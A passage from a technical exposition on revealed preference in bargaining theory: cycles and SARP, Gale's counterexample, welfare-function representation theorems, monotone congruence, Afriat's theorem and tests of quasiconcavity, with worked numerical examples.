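One direction is immediate. For the other, let the relation be direct revealed preference. The selected vector F(S) is then related to everything in S. If another vector y in S were also related to everything in S, it would be related to F(S), meaning that the rule selects y from some set T that contains both. This would violate the weak axiom, which follows from IIA here because the intersection of two convex sets is convex.

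Peters and Wakker use this result to explain why Nash considered an agreement on x in a smaller set to be "of lesser restrictiveness". If agreeing on x means agreeing that x is at least as good as each alternative, a smaller set requires fewer judgements.

A relation can have a unique best element in every convex set and still contain cycles. The weak axiom excludes only cycles of length 2, in which x beats y and y beats x. Whether longer cycles can occur depends on the number of people.

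### Two people

With two people, Pareto optimality and IIA also exclude cycles of length 3. Peters and Wakker prove this by going through the possible positions of the three vectors. In a cycle of three, each vector beats one of the other two and loses to the other, but we can show that one of the three would have to beat both others.

If the middle vector lies above the line between the outer two, the efficient vectors of the triangle are those on its two upper sides. The rule selects a point on one of these sides, and by IIA it must select the same point when that side is the whole feasible set. Since one end of the side beats the other, that end is the point selected from the triangle, and it therefore beats both other corners. If the middle vector lies on or below the line, it is no better for anyone than some point on that line, so whichever outer vector beats the other also beats the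 middle one. The same reasoning applies if one of the three vectors is at least as good for everyone as another.

Cycles of length 4 are possible, although Peters and Wakker remark that their example was not easy to construct. It uses the vectors

a = (9, 1), b = (4, 8), c = (8, 4), d = (1, 9).

The construction starts with an ordering that ranks c highest of the four vectors, followed by d, a and b, and then reverses only the comparison between b and c. Now a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. The rule can still make a best choice from a convex set that contains all four, because any convex set that contains b and c together with a or d also contains a vector that the ordering ranks above all four. For example, (3.4, 8.2) is such a vector and lies between b and d.

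A mild form of continuity excludes this example. Pareto continuity requires that if feasible sets converge to S, and their efficient vectors converge to those of S, then the selected vectors converge to the one selected from S. The line from a through b continues to (1, 12.2). As y moves along it from b to that point, the rule's choice from the segment between a and y changes continuously. The choice starts at a, because a beats b. To move beyond b, it would have to pass through b, and the rule would then select b from a set containing a, which is impossible because a beats b. So the choice stays between a and b, and by IIA it must be a. Hence a beats (1, 12.2) and everything below it, including d, which contradicts the fact that d beats a in the cycle.

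Peters and Wakker prove that when there are two people, Pareto optimality, IIA and Pareto continuity rule out cycles of every length, so the rule satisfies SARP. The proof is by induction on the length of the cycle. The other steps eliminate every arrangement except one in which each vector gives person 1 less than the vector before it, all the way round, which is impossible in a cycle. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that the weak axiom implies SARP for a consumer with two goods and ordinary budget sets. Peters and Wakker's result extends this to all convex sets.

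Pareto continuity is enough for an ordering but not for a real-valued welfare function. Consider the rule that always selects the efficient vector that is best for person 1. It selects (2 + 1/k, 1) from the segment between (2 + 1/k, 1) and (2, 2). As k grows, these selections converge to (2, 1), but the rule selects (2, 2) from the limiting vertical segment. The rule still satisfies Pareto continuity because the sets of efficient vectors do not converge to the limit's efficient set, which contains only (2, 2), whereas the whole of each earlier segment is efficient. The rule reveals the lexicographic order, which no real-valued function represents. Full continuity requires the selected vectors to converge to the vector selected from the limit set whenever the sets converge. A Pareto optimal rule for two people that is continuous in this sense satisfies IIA if and only if it maximises a real-valued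 function.

Strong Pareto optimality excludes several familiar solutions. Sánchez Antón (1996) proves in *Rationality of bargaining solutions*, published in 2000, that a complete and transitive ordering rationalises any two-person rule satisfying IIA, weak Pareto optimality and Pareto continuity. This theorem covers the egalitarian solution, the monotone path solutions and their lexicographic extensions, as well as the Nash solution. Another result, along the lines of Walter Bossert's 1994 theorem on two-person solutions, replaces Pareto continuity with monotonicity assumptions about how the choice responds when the feasible set expands. Bossert's theorem, like Peters and Wakker's, implies that an ordering rationalises the Nash solution, but Sánchez Antón observes that some other well-known solutions fall outside both.

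The existence of an ordering does not guarantee a suitable welfare function. The sets cmp{(t, t + 1)} that we used against the egalitarian solution are rectangles, so they are convex. If they are among the bargaining sets, the earlier argument still applies, and no real-valued, weakly monotone function fits the egalitarian solution exactly, even with lotteries.

### Three people

The argument against cycles of length 3 fails with three people because a whole triangle can be efficient, not just its sides. The rule can then select a vector from the middle of the triangle, so it never has to choose among the corners.

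Peters and Wakker's example works in this way. Suppose each person has a target utility of 1.

- If some feasible vector gives everyone more than 1, the rule considers the vectors that give everyone at least 1 and maximises (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)(x₃ − 1).
- If no feasible vector gives everyone at least 1, the rule maximises x₁x₂x₃.
- If it is possible to give everyone at least 1, but only by holding one person at exactly 1, the rule selects an efficient vector among those that meet the targets. It favours person 3 if person 1 is the one held at 1, person 1 if it is person 2, and person 2 if it is person 3.

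This rule satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA, but it has a cycle. Everywhere on the segment between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), person 2 gets exactly 1, so the rule favours person 1 and selects (2, 1, 1). Between (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1), person 1 gets exactly 1, so it selects (1, 1, 2). Between (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), person 3 gets exactly 1, so it selects (1, 2, 1). Each vector therefore beats the next:

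(2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1).

If the group faces the whole triangle, the rule selects (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), which seems reasonable. The cycle matters if the group faces the segments one after another. Suppose the group starts at (2, 1, 1). An outsider can offer any lottery between (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), then any between (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and finally any between (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). The group accepts the new vector each time and ends up where it started, as Mr Jones does with the estate agent.

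The rule in this example is discontinuous. If person 2 gets 1 + ε at both ends of the first segment, everyone can have more than 1, and the rule selects (1.5, 1 + ε, 1.5). As ε shrinks to zero, this converges to (1.5, 1, 1.5), but at ε = 0 the rule selects (2, 1, 1). Continuity excludes cycles for two people, but it doesn't for three.

### Gale's example

The economist David Gale constructed the counterexample in 1960 for a consumer with three goods. Hosoya (2022), in *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the details. Gale's consumer buys a bundle x when the prices are proportional to

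- 9x₁ + 12x₂ + 16x₃ for good 1,
- 16x₁ + 9x₂ + 12x₃ for good 2,
- 12x₁ + 16x₂ + 9x₃ for good 3.

The demand function is continuous, spends all income and satisfies the weak axiom, but the following purchases start a cycle.

| Prices | Income | Bundle bought | Next bundle | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 16, 12) | 9 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | 9 |
| (340, 440, 330) | 303 | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0.6) | 300 |
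| (410, 400, 300) | 303 | (0.3, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) | 300 |

In each row the consumer could afford the next bundle, so a chain leads from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The formula stays the same when the goods are rotated, so rotating the goods and prices in the table gives another chain of three purchases, from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0). Rotating them again gives a third, from (0, 1, 0) back to (1, 0, 0). Together the three chains form a cycle of nine steps.

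Hosoya found a gap in Gale's argument that no ordering could generate this demand. Gale showed that the demand function violates an integrability condition, but this rules out only orderings with a suitably differentiable utility function. The cycle rules out every ordering, and because Gale also found the cycle, Hosoya still credits him with the discovery.

Peters and Wakker turn this demand function into a bargaining rule by treating quantities of goods as people's utilities and prices as weights. Each vector x has its own weights, and from each convex set S the rule selects an x such that no vector in S has a larger weighted sum under x's weights. The Nash rule works the same way, with weights 1/x₁, 1/x₂ and 1/x₃.

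Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that such a vector exists. The weak axiom guarantees that it is unique, because if two vectors qualified, each would be affordable at the prices at which Gale's consumer buys the other. The rule satisfies IIA because a vector that has the largest weighted sum in S still has it after other vectors become unavailable. It is Pareto optimal because all the weights are positive, and continuous because the weights change continuously with x. But Gale's cycle remains. Since Peters and Wakker require strictly positive utilities, they replace the zeros with 0.001 and adjust the other numbers slightly. Their rule then indirectly prefers (1, 0.001, 0.001) to (0.001, 0.001, 1), that vector to (0.001, 1, 0.001), and that one to (1, 0.001, 0.001).

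So for three or more people, we have to assume SARP itself. A condition that excluded only short cycles would be more appealing, since it would involve only a few choices at a time. Samuelson asked in 1953 whether excluding cycles up to some fixed length would be enough. Wayne Shafer showed in 1977 that it is not enough for three goods, because for any fixed length, some demand function has cycles that are all longer. Peters and Wakker (1996), in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*, extended this result to any larger number of goods. In their earlier paper, they note that Shafer's example, like Gale's, also extends to bargaining rules on convex sets.

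Peters and Wakker find it unfortunate that their result for more than two people requires the stronger axiom, SARP. They also argue that the two-person case is relatively important, since many bargaining problems have two parties, and with more parties, smaller groups could usually make their own agreements. That argument is little help to a planner who applies a choice rule to a whole population. IIA can be defended intuitively by considering a single set that shrinks, but SARP concerns chains of any length. The most natural reason to accept SARP is that one already thinks the choices should come from an ordering.

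### The representation theorem

Peters and Wakker's main theorem is that, for any number of people, a rule is continuous and Pareto optimal and satisfies SARP if and only if it maximises a function W that is strongly monotone and strictly quasiconcave. Strict quasiconcavity means that the vectors at least as good as a given one form a strictly convex set, so any point strictly between two of them lies in the set's interior. The boundaries of these sets have no straight stretches, so a convex feasible set never has two maximisers.

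To construct W, we need enough reference vectors to separate every pair that the rule ranks. Let A be the set of vectors that the rule selects from all segments whose endpoints have rational coordinates. A is countable because there are countably many such segments.

Suppose x beats y. To find a member of A between them, we choose rational vectors x′, slightly worse than x for everyone, and y′, slightly better than y for everyone. Let a be the vector the rule selects from the segment between x′ and y′. As x′ approaches x and y′ approaches y, a approaches x by continuity. Once x′ and y′ are close enough to x and y, a lies just below the segment between x and y, so x beats a. And a beats y, because the rule chooses a from a set containing y′, which is better than y for everyone.

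We can list the members of A as a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let W(x) be the total weight of the members that can be reached from x by a chain of strict preferences. If x beats y, every member that counts towards W(y) also counts towards W(x), because we can add the step from x to y to the start of the chain. At least one member lies between x and y. It counts towards W(x) but not towards W(y), since a chain from y to it would create a cycle. Hence W(x) > W(y), and the rule maximises W.

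Strong monotonicity follows from Pareto optimality, as it did on comprehensive sets.

To show that W is quasiconcave, let z lie strictly between v and w, and suppose the rule's choice from the segment between v and w is on w's side of z. As the endpoint at w moves along the segment to z, the choice moves continuously and can no longer be on w's side of z when the endpoint reaches z. At some point, then, the rule selects z from a segment that contains v, so z beats v. If the choice starts on v's side, z beats w by the same argument. In either case W(z) is greater than the smaller of W(v) and W(w). A further continuity argument shows that the quasiconcavity is strict.

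Conversely, and more surprisingly, a rule that maximises a strongly monotone and strictly quasiconcave W is continuous even if W has jumps. This requires everyone's utility to be strictly positive. If feasible vectors can contain zeros, a continuous, Pareto optimal rule that satisfies SARP still maximises such a function, but a rule that maximises such a function may not be continuous.

### Why the welfare function may be discontinuous

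The theorem therefore gives a welfare function but not necessarily a continuous one. Peters and Wakker note that a counterexample can be adapted from one in Hurwicz and Richter (1971), *Revealed preference without demand continuity assumptions*. The problem can arise with a two-person rule.

Consider two curves that coincide to the right of (2, 2) and separate to the left of it. The lower curve is x₂ = 4/x₁. The upper curve is x₂ = φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) equals 4/x₁ when x₁ is at least 2 and 4/x₁ + (2 − x₁)² when x₁ is smaller. Both curves pass through (4, 1), but when x₁ = 1 the lower curve is at (1, 4) and the upper one at (1, 5). Define

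- W(x) = x₁x₂ − 4 below the lower curve;
- W(x) = 1 + x₂ − φ(x₁) on or above the upper curve;
- W(x) = (x₂ − 4/x₁)/(2 − x₁)² elsewhere, which increases from 0 on the lower curve to 1 on the upper one.

W jumps to the right of (2, 2), where there is no space between the curves. It is 1 at (4, 1) but close to 0 just below that point. Still, W is strongly monotone and strictly quasiconcave, and it has a maximiser on every compact convex set. By the theorem, the rule that maximises it is continuous. The choice from a convex set depends on the slopes of W's level curves, and these slopes do not jump.

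We could try to replace W with a continuous function V that fits the same choices. But small steps like those we took with the Nash rule reveal too much. Steps just below the lower curve lead from (1, 4) to (4, 1 − ε) for every ε > 0, and steps just above the upper curve lead from (4, 1 + ε) to (1, 5). Since (1, 5) also beats (1, 4),

V(4, 1 + ε) > V(1, 5) > V(1, 4) > V(4, 1 − ε).

As ε shrinks to zero, both ends approach (4, 1), but the values of V at the two ends still differ by at least V(1, 5) − V(1, 4). So every function that fits this rule is discontinuous at (4, 1).

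This cannot happen in the central theorem for comprehensive sets, because the rule compares any two vectors directly and closed-graph continuity preserves that comparison in the limit. On convex sets, comparing two vectors may require a chain of comparisons. Continuity preserves each link in the limit, but the chain needs more and more links as ε shrinks, so the comparison between its ends may not hold in the limit.

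### What would make it continuous?

Most known results come from consumer theory, where the feasible sets are ordinary budget sets. Hosoya presents Hirofumi Uzawa's 1959 theorem with one condition strengthened to close a gap. Suppose that a consumer's demand function satisfies SARP, and that the consumer always spends all income and buys each nonzero bundle at some prices and income. Suppose also that, near any given prices, the change in the bundle is at most some fixed multiple of the change in income. Then we obtain a continuous ordering by ranking x at least as high as y unless y is indirectly revealed preferred to x. By Debreu's theorem, a continuous utility function represents this ordering.

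The income condition excludes the function with two curves. If its arguments are quantities of two goods and good 1 costs 1.1 times as much as good 2, raising income from about 4.195 to 4.198 (in units of good 2) increases the quantity of good 1 from about 1.91 to 1.97, which is about twenty times the rise in income. At a relative price of 1.01, the quantity rises about two hundred times as fast as income over some range of incomes, so no fixed multiple limits the rate near equal prices.

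Without such a condition, we can often still get upper semicontinuity, which is half of continuity. It means that the function's value at a limit is never below the limit of its values along the way, so the function can jump up there but not down. The function with two curves has this property. In *An Elementary Proof in Rational Choice Theory Revisited*, Lahiri (1997) proves that with two goods, a demand function that spends all income and satisfies the weak axiom has an upper semicontinuous, strictly monotone and strictly quasiconcave utility function, provided that the consumer buys each strictly positive bundle in some situation. For more general cases, Reny (2014) notes in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* that Hurwicz and Richter's conditions guarantee upper semicontinuity on the set of bundles the consumer actually buys, but not on the set of all bundles.

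Two continuous utility functions can fit the same choices but rank the options differently. For the Nash rule, continuity determines every comparison that choices from convex sets leave open. But *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) recounts that in 1977 Andreu Mas-Colell found a continuous demand function that fits two continuous utility functions with different rankings. In such a case, even complete knowledge of the consumer's demand does not determine how some pairs of bundles rank.

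If we know the choices from only some budget sets, choices of just two bundles can force utility to jump. In an example of Reny's, a consumer buys (1, 0) at prices (1 − 1/n, 1) for every n from 2 upwards, and (0, 1) at prices (1, 2). Suppose that any bundle the consumer could have bought with money to spare is strictly worse than the one bought. Then (0, 1) is better than (1, 0), because (1, 0) was the cheaper bundle at prices (1, 2). But for every k, (0, 1 − 1/k) is worse than (1, 0), because it is cheaper at the prices (1 − 1/n, 1) whenever n > k. Utility must therefore jump up at (0, 1). The example requires infinitely many purchases. For any finite record that satisfies SARP, there is a continuous and increasing utility function under which each purchase is the only best choice, according to the survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), *Revealed preference and revealed preference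 cycles*.

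## What if only some feasible sets are observed?

An arbitrator who has settled a dozen disputes has chosen from only a dozen feasible sets. Most pairs of utility vectors never appear together in any of them, so we cannot find an ordering by looking up what the arbitrator selects from cmp{x, y}. Richter's theorem still guarantees that some ordering fits the decisions if they satisfy congruence, but that ordering may rank one outcome above another that is better for everyone. We have to build monotonicity into the axiom to prevent this.

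### A conflict that congruence misses

Suppose that nobody can throw utility away, and that the rule selects

- (1, 4) from {(1, 4), (4, 3)},
- (3, 2) from {(3, 2), (2, 5)}.

The two sets have no vector in common, so the choices satisfy congruence. Each choice also looks reasonable on its own, because neither rejected vector is better for both people than the selected one. But (4, 3) is better for both than (3, 2), and (2, 5) is better for both than (1, 4). A weakly monotone W that fits the choices would therefore have to satisfy

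W(1, 4) ≥ W(4, 3) > W(3, 2) ≥ W(2, 5) > W(1, 4),

which is impossible. The weak inequalities come from the choices and the strict ones from monotonicity, so the contradiction arises even if the rule may leave out some maximisers.

With free disposal, the hull cmp{(1, 4), (4, 3)} also contains (3, 2), and cmp{(3, 2), (2, 5)} also contains (1, 4). If the rule makes the same selections from these hulls as from the original sets, it chooses (1, 4) over (3, 2) in the first and (3, 2) over (1, 4) in the second, which directly violates the weak axiom.

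### Monotone congruence

Here, x dominates y if nobody is worse off in x than in y, and strictly dominates y if somebody is also better off. Nishimura and colleagues extend Richter's chains to mixed chains, which can step from x to y if the rule selects x from a set that contains y or if x dominates y. Their monotone congruence axiom has two clauses, which apply whenever a mixed chain leads from x to y.

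- Congruence clause: if the rule selects y from X, and x is feasible in X, then the rule selects x from X.
- Dominance clause: y does not strictly dominate x.

In the example, a mixed chain leads from (4, 3) to (3, 2) by dominance, to (2, 5) by choice, and to (1, 4) by dominance. The rule selects (1, 4) from a set that contains (4, 3), so by the congruence clause it should select (4, 3) too. The dominance clause is needed to exclude rules that select too many vectors. A rule that selects both vectors from {(1, 1), (2, 2)} satisfies the congruence clause, since it rejects nothing, but it violates the dominance clause by selecting (1, 1) when (2, 2) is available.

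Under the monotone version of Richter's theorem, a rule satisfies both clauses if and only if some complete and transitive ordering rationalises it and ranks x above y whenever x strictly dominates y. The theorem holds on any domain, and the options need not be utility vectors. In later work, Nishimura and colleagues replace dominance with any reflexive and transitive relation. For lotteries over money, the relation could be first-order stochastic dominance, under which one lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every amount. If each option dominates only itself, the theorem reduces to Richter's.

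The 2013 proof adds imaginary choices to the record. Whenever x strictly dominates y, we add the feasible set {x, y}, if it is not already there, and suppose the rule selects only x from it. The direct revealed preferences in the enlarged record are then exactly the steps allowed in a mixed chain. The congruence clause implies that the original choices satisfy ordinary congruence in the enlarged record, and the dominance clause implies that the added choices do too. Richter's theorem therefore gives an ordering that fits all the choices, and this ordering is monotone because it fits the added ones.

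If all the feasible sets are comprehensive, monotone congruence is equivalent to ordinary congruence together with strong Pareto optimality. When a choice step from a to b is followed by a dominance step from b to c, the set that contains b also contains c, so the chain can go directly from a to c. Dominance therefore matters only at the start of a chain, and strong Pareto optimality deals with that case. Nishimura and colleagues obtain a similar result for consumers, replacing strong Pareto optimality with the condition that shoppers spend their whole income.

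Maximin violates the dominance clause because it selects (3, 3) from cmp{(6, 3)} although (6, 3) strictly dominates it. To cover maximin, we can count x as dominating y only when x ≫ y or x = y. The theorem still applies and gives a weakly monotone ordering.

### Two obstacles to continuity

The ordering from this theorem may not be continuous, even if the comparisons we start from are. Dominance in the usual sense is a closed relation. If xᵏ dominates yᵏ for every k, and both sequences converge, the limit of the first dominates the limit of the second. We can extend dominance to a complete ordering by comparing sums, which gives a continuous ordering, or lexicographically, which does not. Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that an extension exists, but not that a continuous one does.

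The other obstacle is that joining comparisons into chains can turn a closed relation into one that isn't closed. Suppose the kth vector in a sequence is (6/k, 6 − 6/k), so the sequence begins (6, 0), (3, 3), (2, 4). Suppose also that the rule selects only the kth vector from the hull of the kth and (k+1)th vectors. A chain then leads from (6, 0) to every later vector. These vectors converge to (0, 6), but no chain leads from (6, 0) to (0, 6).

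Now suppose the rule also selects only (0, 6) from cmp{(0, 6), (6, 0)}. No chain leads back to (0, 6), so the choices satisfy monotone congruence and some monotone ordering fits them. A continuous W, however, would have to satisfy

W(0, 6) > W(6, 0) > W(3, 3) > W(2, 4) > ...

while the values on the right converge to W(0, 6), which is impossible. On the inclusive reading, the record causes no difficulty, because the sum is 6 at every one of these vectors.

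### The theorem for finitely many feasible sets

The example requires infinitely many feasible sets. With finitely many, Nishimura and colleagues show that monotone congruence is enough for continuity too. They assume that

- the domain is a finite collection of nonempty compact sets,
- the rule selects a closed set of options from each of them,
- dominance is a closed relation,
- the options form a locally compact and separable metric space, as the nonnegative utility vectors do.

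Under these conditions, a rule satisfies monotone congruence if and only if it exactly maximises a continuous W that is higher at one option than at another whenever the first strictly dominates the second. For utility vectors with the usual dominance relation, W is strongly monotone. The feasible sets need not be convex or comprehensive.

Finiteness matters because it limits the length of chains. Suppose a chain uses the same feasible set X twice, stepping first from a selected vector a, and later from a selected vector b to a vector c. Since c is in X, the chain can step directly from a to c, skipping the steps in between. A chain therefore never needs more choice steps than there are feasible sets. Now suppose the endpoints of a sequence of such chains converge. The vectors in between lie in finitely many compact sets, so they also converge along a subsequence. Each step still holds in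 the limit, so the relation formed by all mixed chains is closed. In the infinite example, reaching the kth vector from (6, 0) takes k − 1 choices from different sets, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every k.

We can now use Levin's 1983 theorem in place of Szpilrajn's. It states that on a space of this kind, every closed, reflexive and transitive relation has a complete extension that preserves strict preferences and can be represented by a continuous function. When the space is compact, the proof starts with continuous functions that never fall as we move up the relation. Whenever x does not rank at least as high as y, one of these functions is greater at y than at x. Countably many of them separate all such pairs, and adding these with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives the required function. Peters and Wakker used similar weights for convex sets, but added functions that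 jump from 0 to 1, which is why their W could jump.

The resulting W fits the choices exactly, for the same reason as the ordering in Richter's proof.

The condition that dominance is closed excludes ≫, the relation we used for maximin. We have (3 + 1/k, 3 + 1/k) ≫ (3, 2) for every k, but the limit (3, 3) is better than (3, 2) only for person 2, so (3, 3) ≫ (3, 2) is false.

Suppose the only observation is that the egalitarian solution selects (3, 3) alone from cmp{(6, 3)}. This choice satisfies monotone congruence with the restricted relation, and a weakly monotone ordering fits it. But, as we saw, no continuous, weakly monotone W fits it exactly.

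The result also holds for some infinite records. Nishimura and colleagues consider an economist who has estimated how a household's purchases vary with income at a few fixed price vectors. A chain never needs to include the same price vector more than once, even at different incomes, so chains still have a maximum length. If limits of chosen bundles are also chosen, the same axiom guarantees that a continuous utility function exists.

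### When the record shows only one acceptable choice

An arbitrator's files normally show the outcome of each dispute, not every outcome the arbitrator would have accepted, so it is safer to require only that each recorded choice is among the maximisers of W. Afriat's 1967 theorem gives the condition under which such a W exists for a consumer who buys bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ on finitely many occasions t.

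If xˢ was affordable when the consumer bought xᵗ, then xᵗ is at least as good as xˢ. If xˢ would have left money over, xᵗ is strictly better, because the consumer could have bought a little more of everything than xˢ contains. Afriat's condition, now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), excludes cycles of such comparisons in which at least one is strict. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases maximise some continuous, concave and strongly monotone utility function.

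In the proof that Dziewulski and colleagues give, GARP makes it possible to find a utility level uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each purchase such that, for all s and t,

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

Here λᵗ is roughly the value of an extra unit of money on occasion t. The utility function is then

U(x) = min over t of {uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)}.

If the consumer could afford x on occasion t, the term for t is at most uᵗ, so U(x) ≤ uᵗ. The inequalities guarantee that U(xᵗ) = uᵗ, so nothing the consumer could afford on that occasion is better than xᵗ.

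Unlike budget sets, the staircases in this subject do not have straight frontiers. Forges and Minelli's *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* extends the result to nonlinear sets by replacing the cost difference pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) with a function gᵗ(x) that is negative inside the set, zero on its frontier and positive outside. The construction of U is otherwise the same, but U need not be concave.

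Nishimura and colleagues remove the remaining structure with a condition they call generalised cyclical consistency. For comprehensive sets, it concerns any cycle in which the rule selects x₁ from X₁, x₂ from X₂ and so on up to xₖ from Xₖ, and each vector is also feasible in the next set, with X₁ following Xₖ. The condition requires that no vector in the cycle is strictly dominated by anything in the next set, and that no selected vector is strictly dominated in its own set.

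This condition is equivalent to the dominance clause of monotone congruence, so the two readings of "maximises" differ only by the congruence clause. The dominance clause alone guarantees a monotone ordering that has every recorded choice among its maximisers. Adding the congruence clause guarantees one whose maximisers in each observed set are exactly the recorded choices. With finitely many compact sets and the other conditions above, W can be continuous in both cases. For strongly monotone functions, a finite record of this kind therefore cannot refute continuity unless it already refutes monotone maximisation.

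### Testing three disputes

Suppose an arbitrator has made the following decisions.

| Dispute | Feasible set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cmp{(7, 2), (5, 5)} | (7, 2) |
| 2 | cmp{(4, 4), (3, 7)} | (4, 4) |
| 3 | cmp{(2, 6), (8, 3)} | (2, 6) |

No two decisions conflict, because no two of the selected vectors are both feasible in each other's sets. But (4, 4) was feasible in dispute 1, where (5, 5) was better for both people. Likewise, (2, 6) was feasible in dispute 2, where (3, 7) was better for both, and (7, 2) was feasible in dispute 3, where (8, 3) was better for both. Hence

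W(7, 2) > W(4, 4) > W(2, 6) > W(7, 2),

and no weakly monotone function fits the record, even inclusively.

Now replace (8, 3) in dispute 3 with (6, 3). The vector (7, 2) is no longer feasible there, so the cycle disappears. We can construct a W with Forges and Minelli's formula. For each dispute k, let gₖ(x) be the smallest number, positive or negative, that we can subtract from everyone's utility in x so that the result is no larger in any coordinate than one of the corners of the feasible set. Then

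W(x) = min{2 + g₁(x), 1 + g₂(x), 2g₃(x)}

fits the new record. Every vector in the first set has g₁(x) ≤ 0, so its welfare is at most 2, and (7, 2) reaches 2. Similarly, welfare is at most 1 in the second set, where (4, 4) reaches it, and at most 0 in the third, where (2, 6) does. These gₖ are continuous and rise when everyone gains, so W is continuous and weakly monotone. The fit is only inclusive, since (5, 5) also has a welfare of 2.

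The new record implies that (7, 2) is better than (4, 4), which is better than (2, 6), which is at least as good as (6, 3). It leaves many other comparisons open, such as how (7, 2) compares with (8, 1). For records of purchases, Nishimura and colleagues prove that if every continuous and strongly monotone function that fits inclusively ranks x at least as high as y, then a mixed chain leads from x to y. Their argument, which also works for other finite records of compact sets, is that if no chain leads from x to y, we can add an imaginary choice of y from {x, y} without creating a contradiction. On the full comprehensive domain, by contrast, the choices determine the whole ordering.

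We can test for symmetry similarly by letting x dominate y if x is at least as good for everyone as some rearrangement of y. The new third dispute alone then fails the test. The vector (6, 3) strictly dominates (6, 2), which is (2, 6) with the two people exchanged, so no symmetric and strongly monotone W has (2, 6) among its maximisers. The arbitrator may still be maximising a function that treats the two people differently.

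A record that fails the test may still come close to passing. Dziewulski and colleagues describe Afriat's 1973 index for consumers, which measures how much of each budget we have to ignore before the cycles disappear. We can apply the same idea to the original three disputes by shrinking each feasible set towards the origin by a factor e and requiring the decision to be at least as good as only the vectors that remain. The cycle persists as long as the third set contains (7, 2). The relevant corner of that set is now (8e, 3e), so e must be at least 7/8. The arbitrator's decisions are therefore consistent with a monotone W if we allow the arbitrator to waste slightly more than an eighth of the utility in each set.

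### Can choices refute a preference for compromise?

Ok and Zhou's compromise condition makes W quasiconcave, so a mixture of two vectors is always at least as good as the worse of the two. Afriat's theorem implies that purchases from ordinary budget sets cannot refute this property. If any locally non-satiated preference fits the observed purchases, a concave utility function fits them too, and concave functions are quasiconcave. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) conclude that convexity of preferences cannot be tested with linear budgets.

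Choices from other feasible sets can refute quasiconcavity. Suppose a group selects (1, 8) from cmp{(1, 8), (5, 5)} and (8, 1) from cmp{(8, 1), (5, 5)}. The sum of squares fits both choices exactly, since it is 65 at each selected vector and 50 at (5, 5). But any weakly monotone W that fits must rank both selected vectors at least as high as (5, 5), and therefore above (4.5, 4.5), which is worse for everyone. Since (4.5, 4.5) is halfway between the selected vectors, W can't be quasiconcave. Allowing lotteries within each feasible set would not change this conclusion.

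Quah and Tang (2026) turn this kind of argument into a general test in *Revealed Convex Preference*. Take any finite group of selected vectors. If W is quasiconcave, every mixture of these vectors is at least as good as the worst one in the group. So is any vector that the rule has chosen over one of these mixtures. Adding all of these to the group allows further mixtures, which are also at least as good as the worst vector, and so on. The record passes if every such group contains at least one vector that could be the worst, meaning that the choices and monotonicity do not place it strictly above anything in the enlarged collection. The example fails because (1, 8) and (8, 1) are both strictly better than their midpoint, so neither could be the worst of the two.

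With n selected vectors there are up to 2ⁿ groups, but Quah and Tang show that n checks are enough. We start with all the selected vectors, remove those that could be the worst, and repeat with the rest until we can remove no more. The record passes if and only if no vectors are left.

They also explain why linear frontiers are special. Suppose that, for every feasible set, the vectors outside it form a convex set, and so do the vectors that no feasible vector strictly dominates. Then a record that fits some strongly monotone ordering also fits a quasiconcave one. Ordinary budget sets meet this condition. A bargaining set with a bulging frontier usually doesn't, because a mixture of two infeasible vectors can be feasible.

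The exact reading makes compromise testable even on a linear frontier. Suppose the group can choose any vector whose sum is at most 12 and accepts only (8, 4) and (4, 8). No quasiconcave W fits this exactly, because (6, 6) would have to be at least as good as the two accepted vectors, and so would be accepted too. If the record shows only that the group chose (8, 4) once and (4, 8) once, the sum of the entries fits. Like the sum, Afriat's concave function would make every mixture of the two vectors optimal. But Nishimura and colleagues show that a continuous, strongly monotone function can have these two vectors as its only maximisers, so the record contains no evidence for the indifference implied by the concave function.

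Requiring both continuity and quasiconcavity can be more demanding than requiring each separately. The following record is a variant of an example by Quah and Tang:

- from cmp{(0, 3), (2, 2)}, the group selects (0, 3);
- from cmp{(6, 0), (1, 4)}, it selects (6, 0).

The second choice implies that (6, 0) is strictly better than (0, 3), since (1, 4) is better for everyone than (0, 3). If W is continuous, (6 − ε, 0) is also better than (0, 3) for a small enough ε > 0. By quasiconcavity, every mixture of (6 − ε, 0) and (0, 3) is then at least as good as (0, 3). But the line between them passes just below (2, 2), so one of these mixtures is worse for everyone than (2, 2). Since (2, 2) is no better than (0, 3), that mixture is worse than (0, 3), which is a contradiction.

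A continuous W fits the record if it need not be quasiconcave, because the choices contain no cycle. A quasiconcave W also fits if it need not be continuous. One such function equals x₁ + 2x₂ when that total is at most 6, except at (6, 0), and x₁ + x₂ + 100 everywhere else. Quah and Tang point out that their example contradicts an equivalence published by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock in 2014, which implied that whenever a quasiconcave function fits such a record, a continuous and concave one does too.

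### Bargaining data without utilities

All these tests assume that we know each person's utility in every feasible outcome. Records of real negotiations are more likely to contain amounts of money, and the test is then whether any plausible utilities would make the agreements maximise a given welfare function. Suppose two people get nothing if they disagree, and each person's utility is an unknown increasing and concave function of their own money that equals zero when they get nothing.

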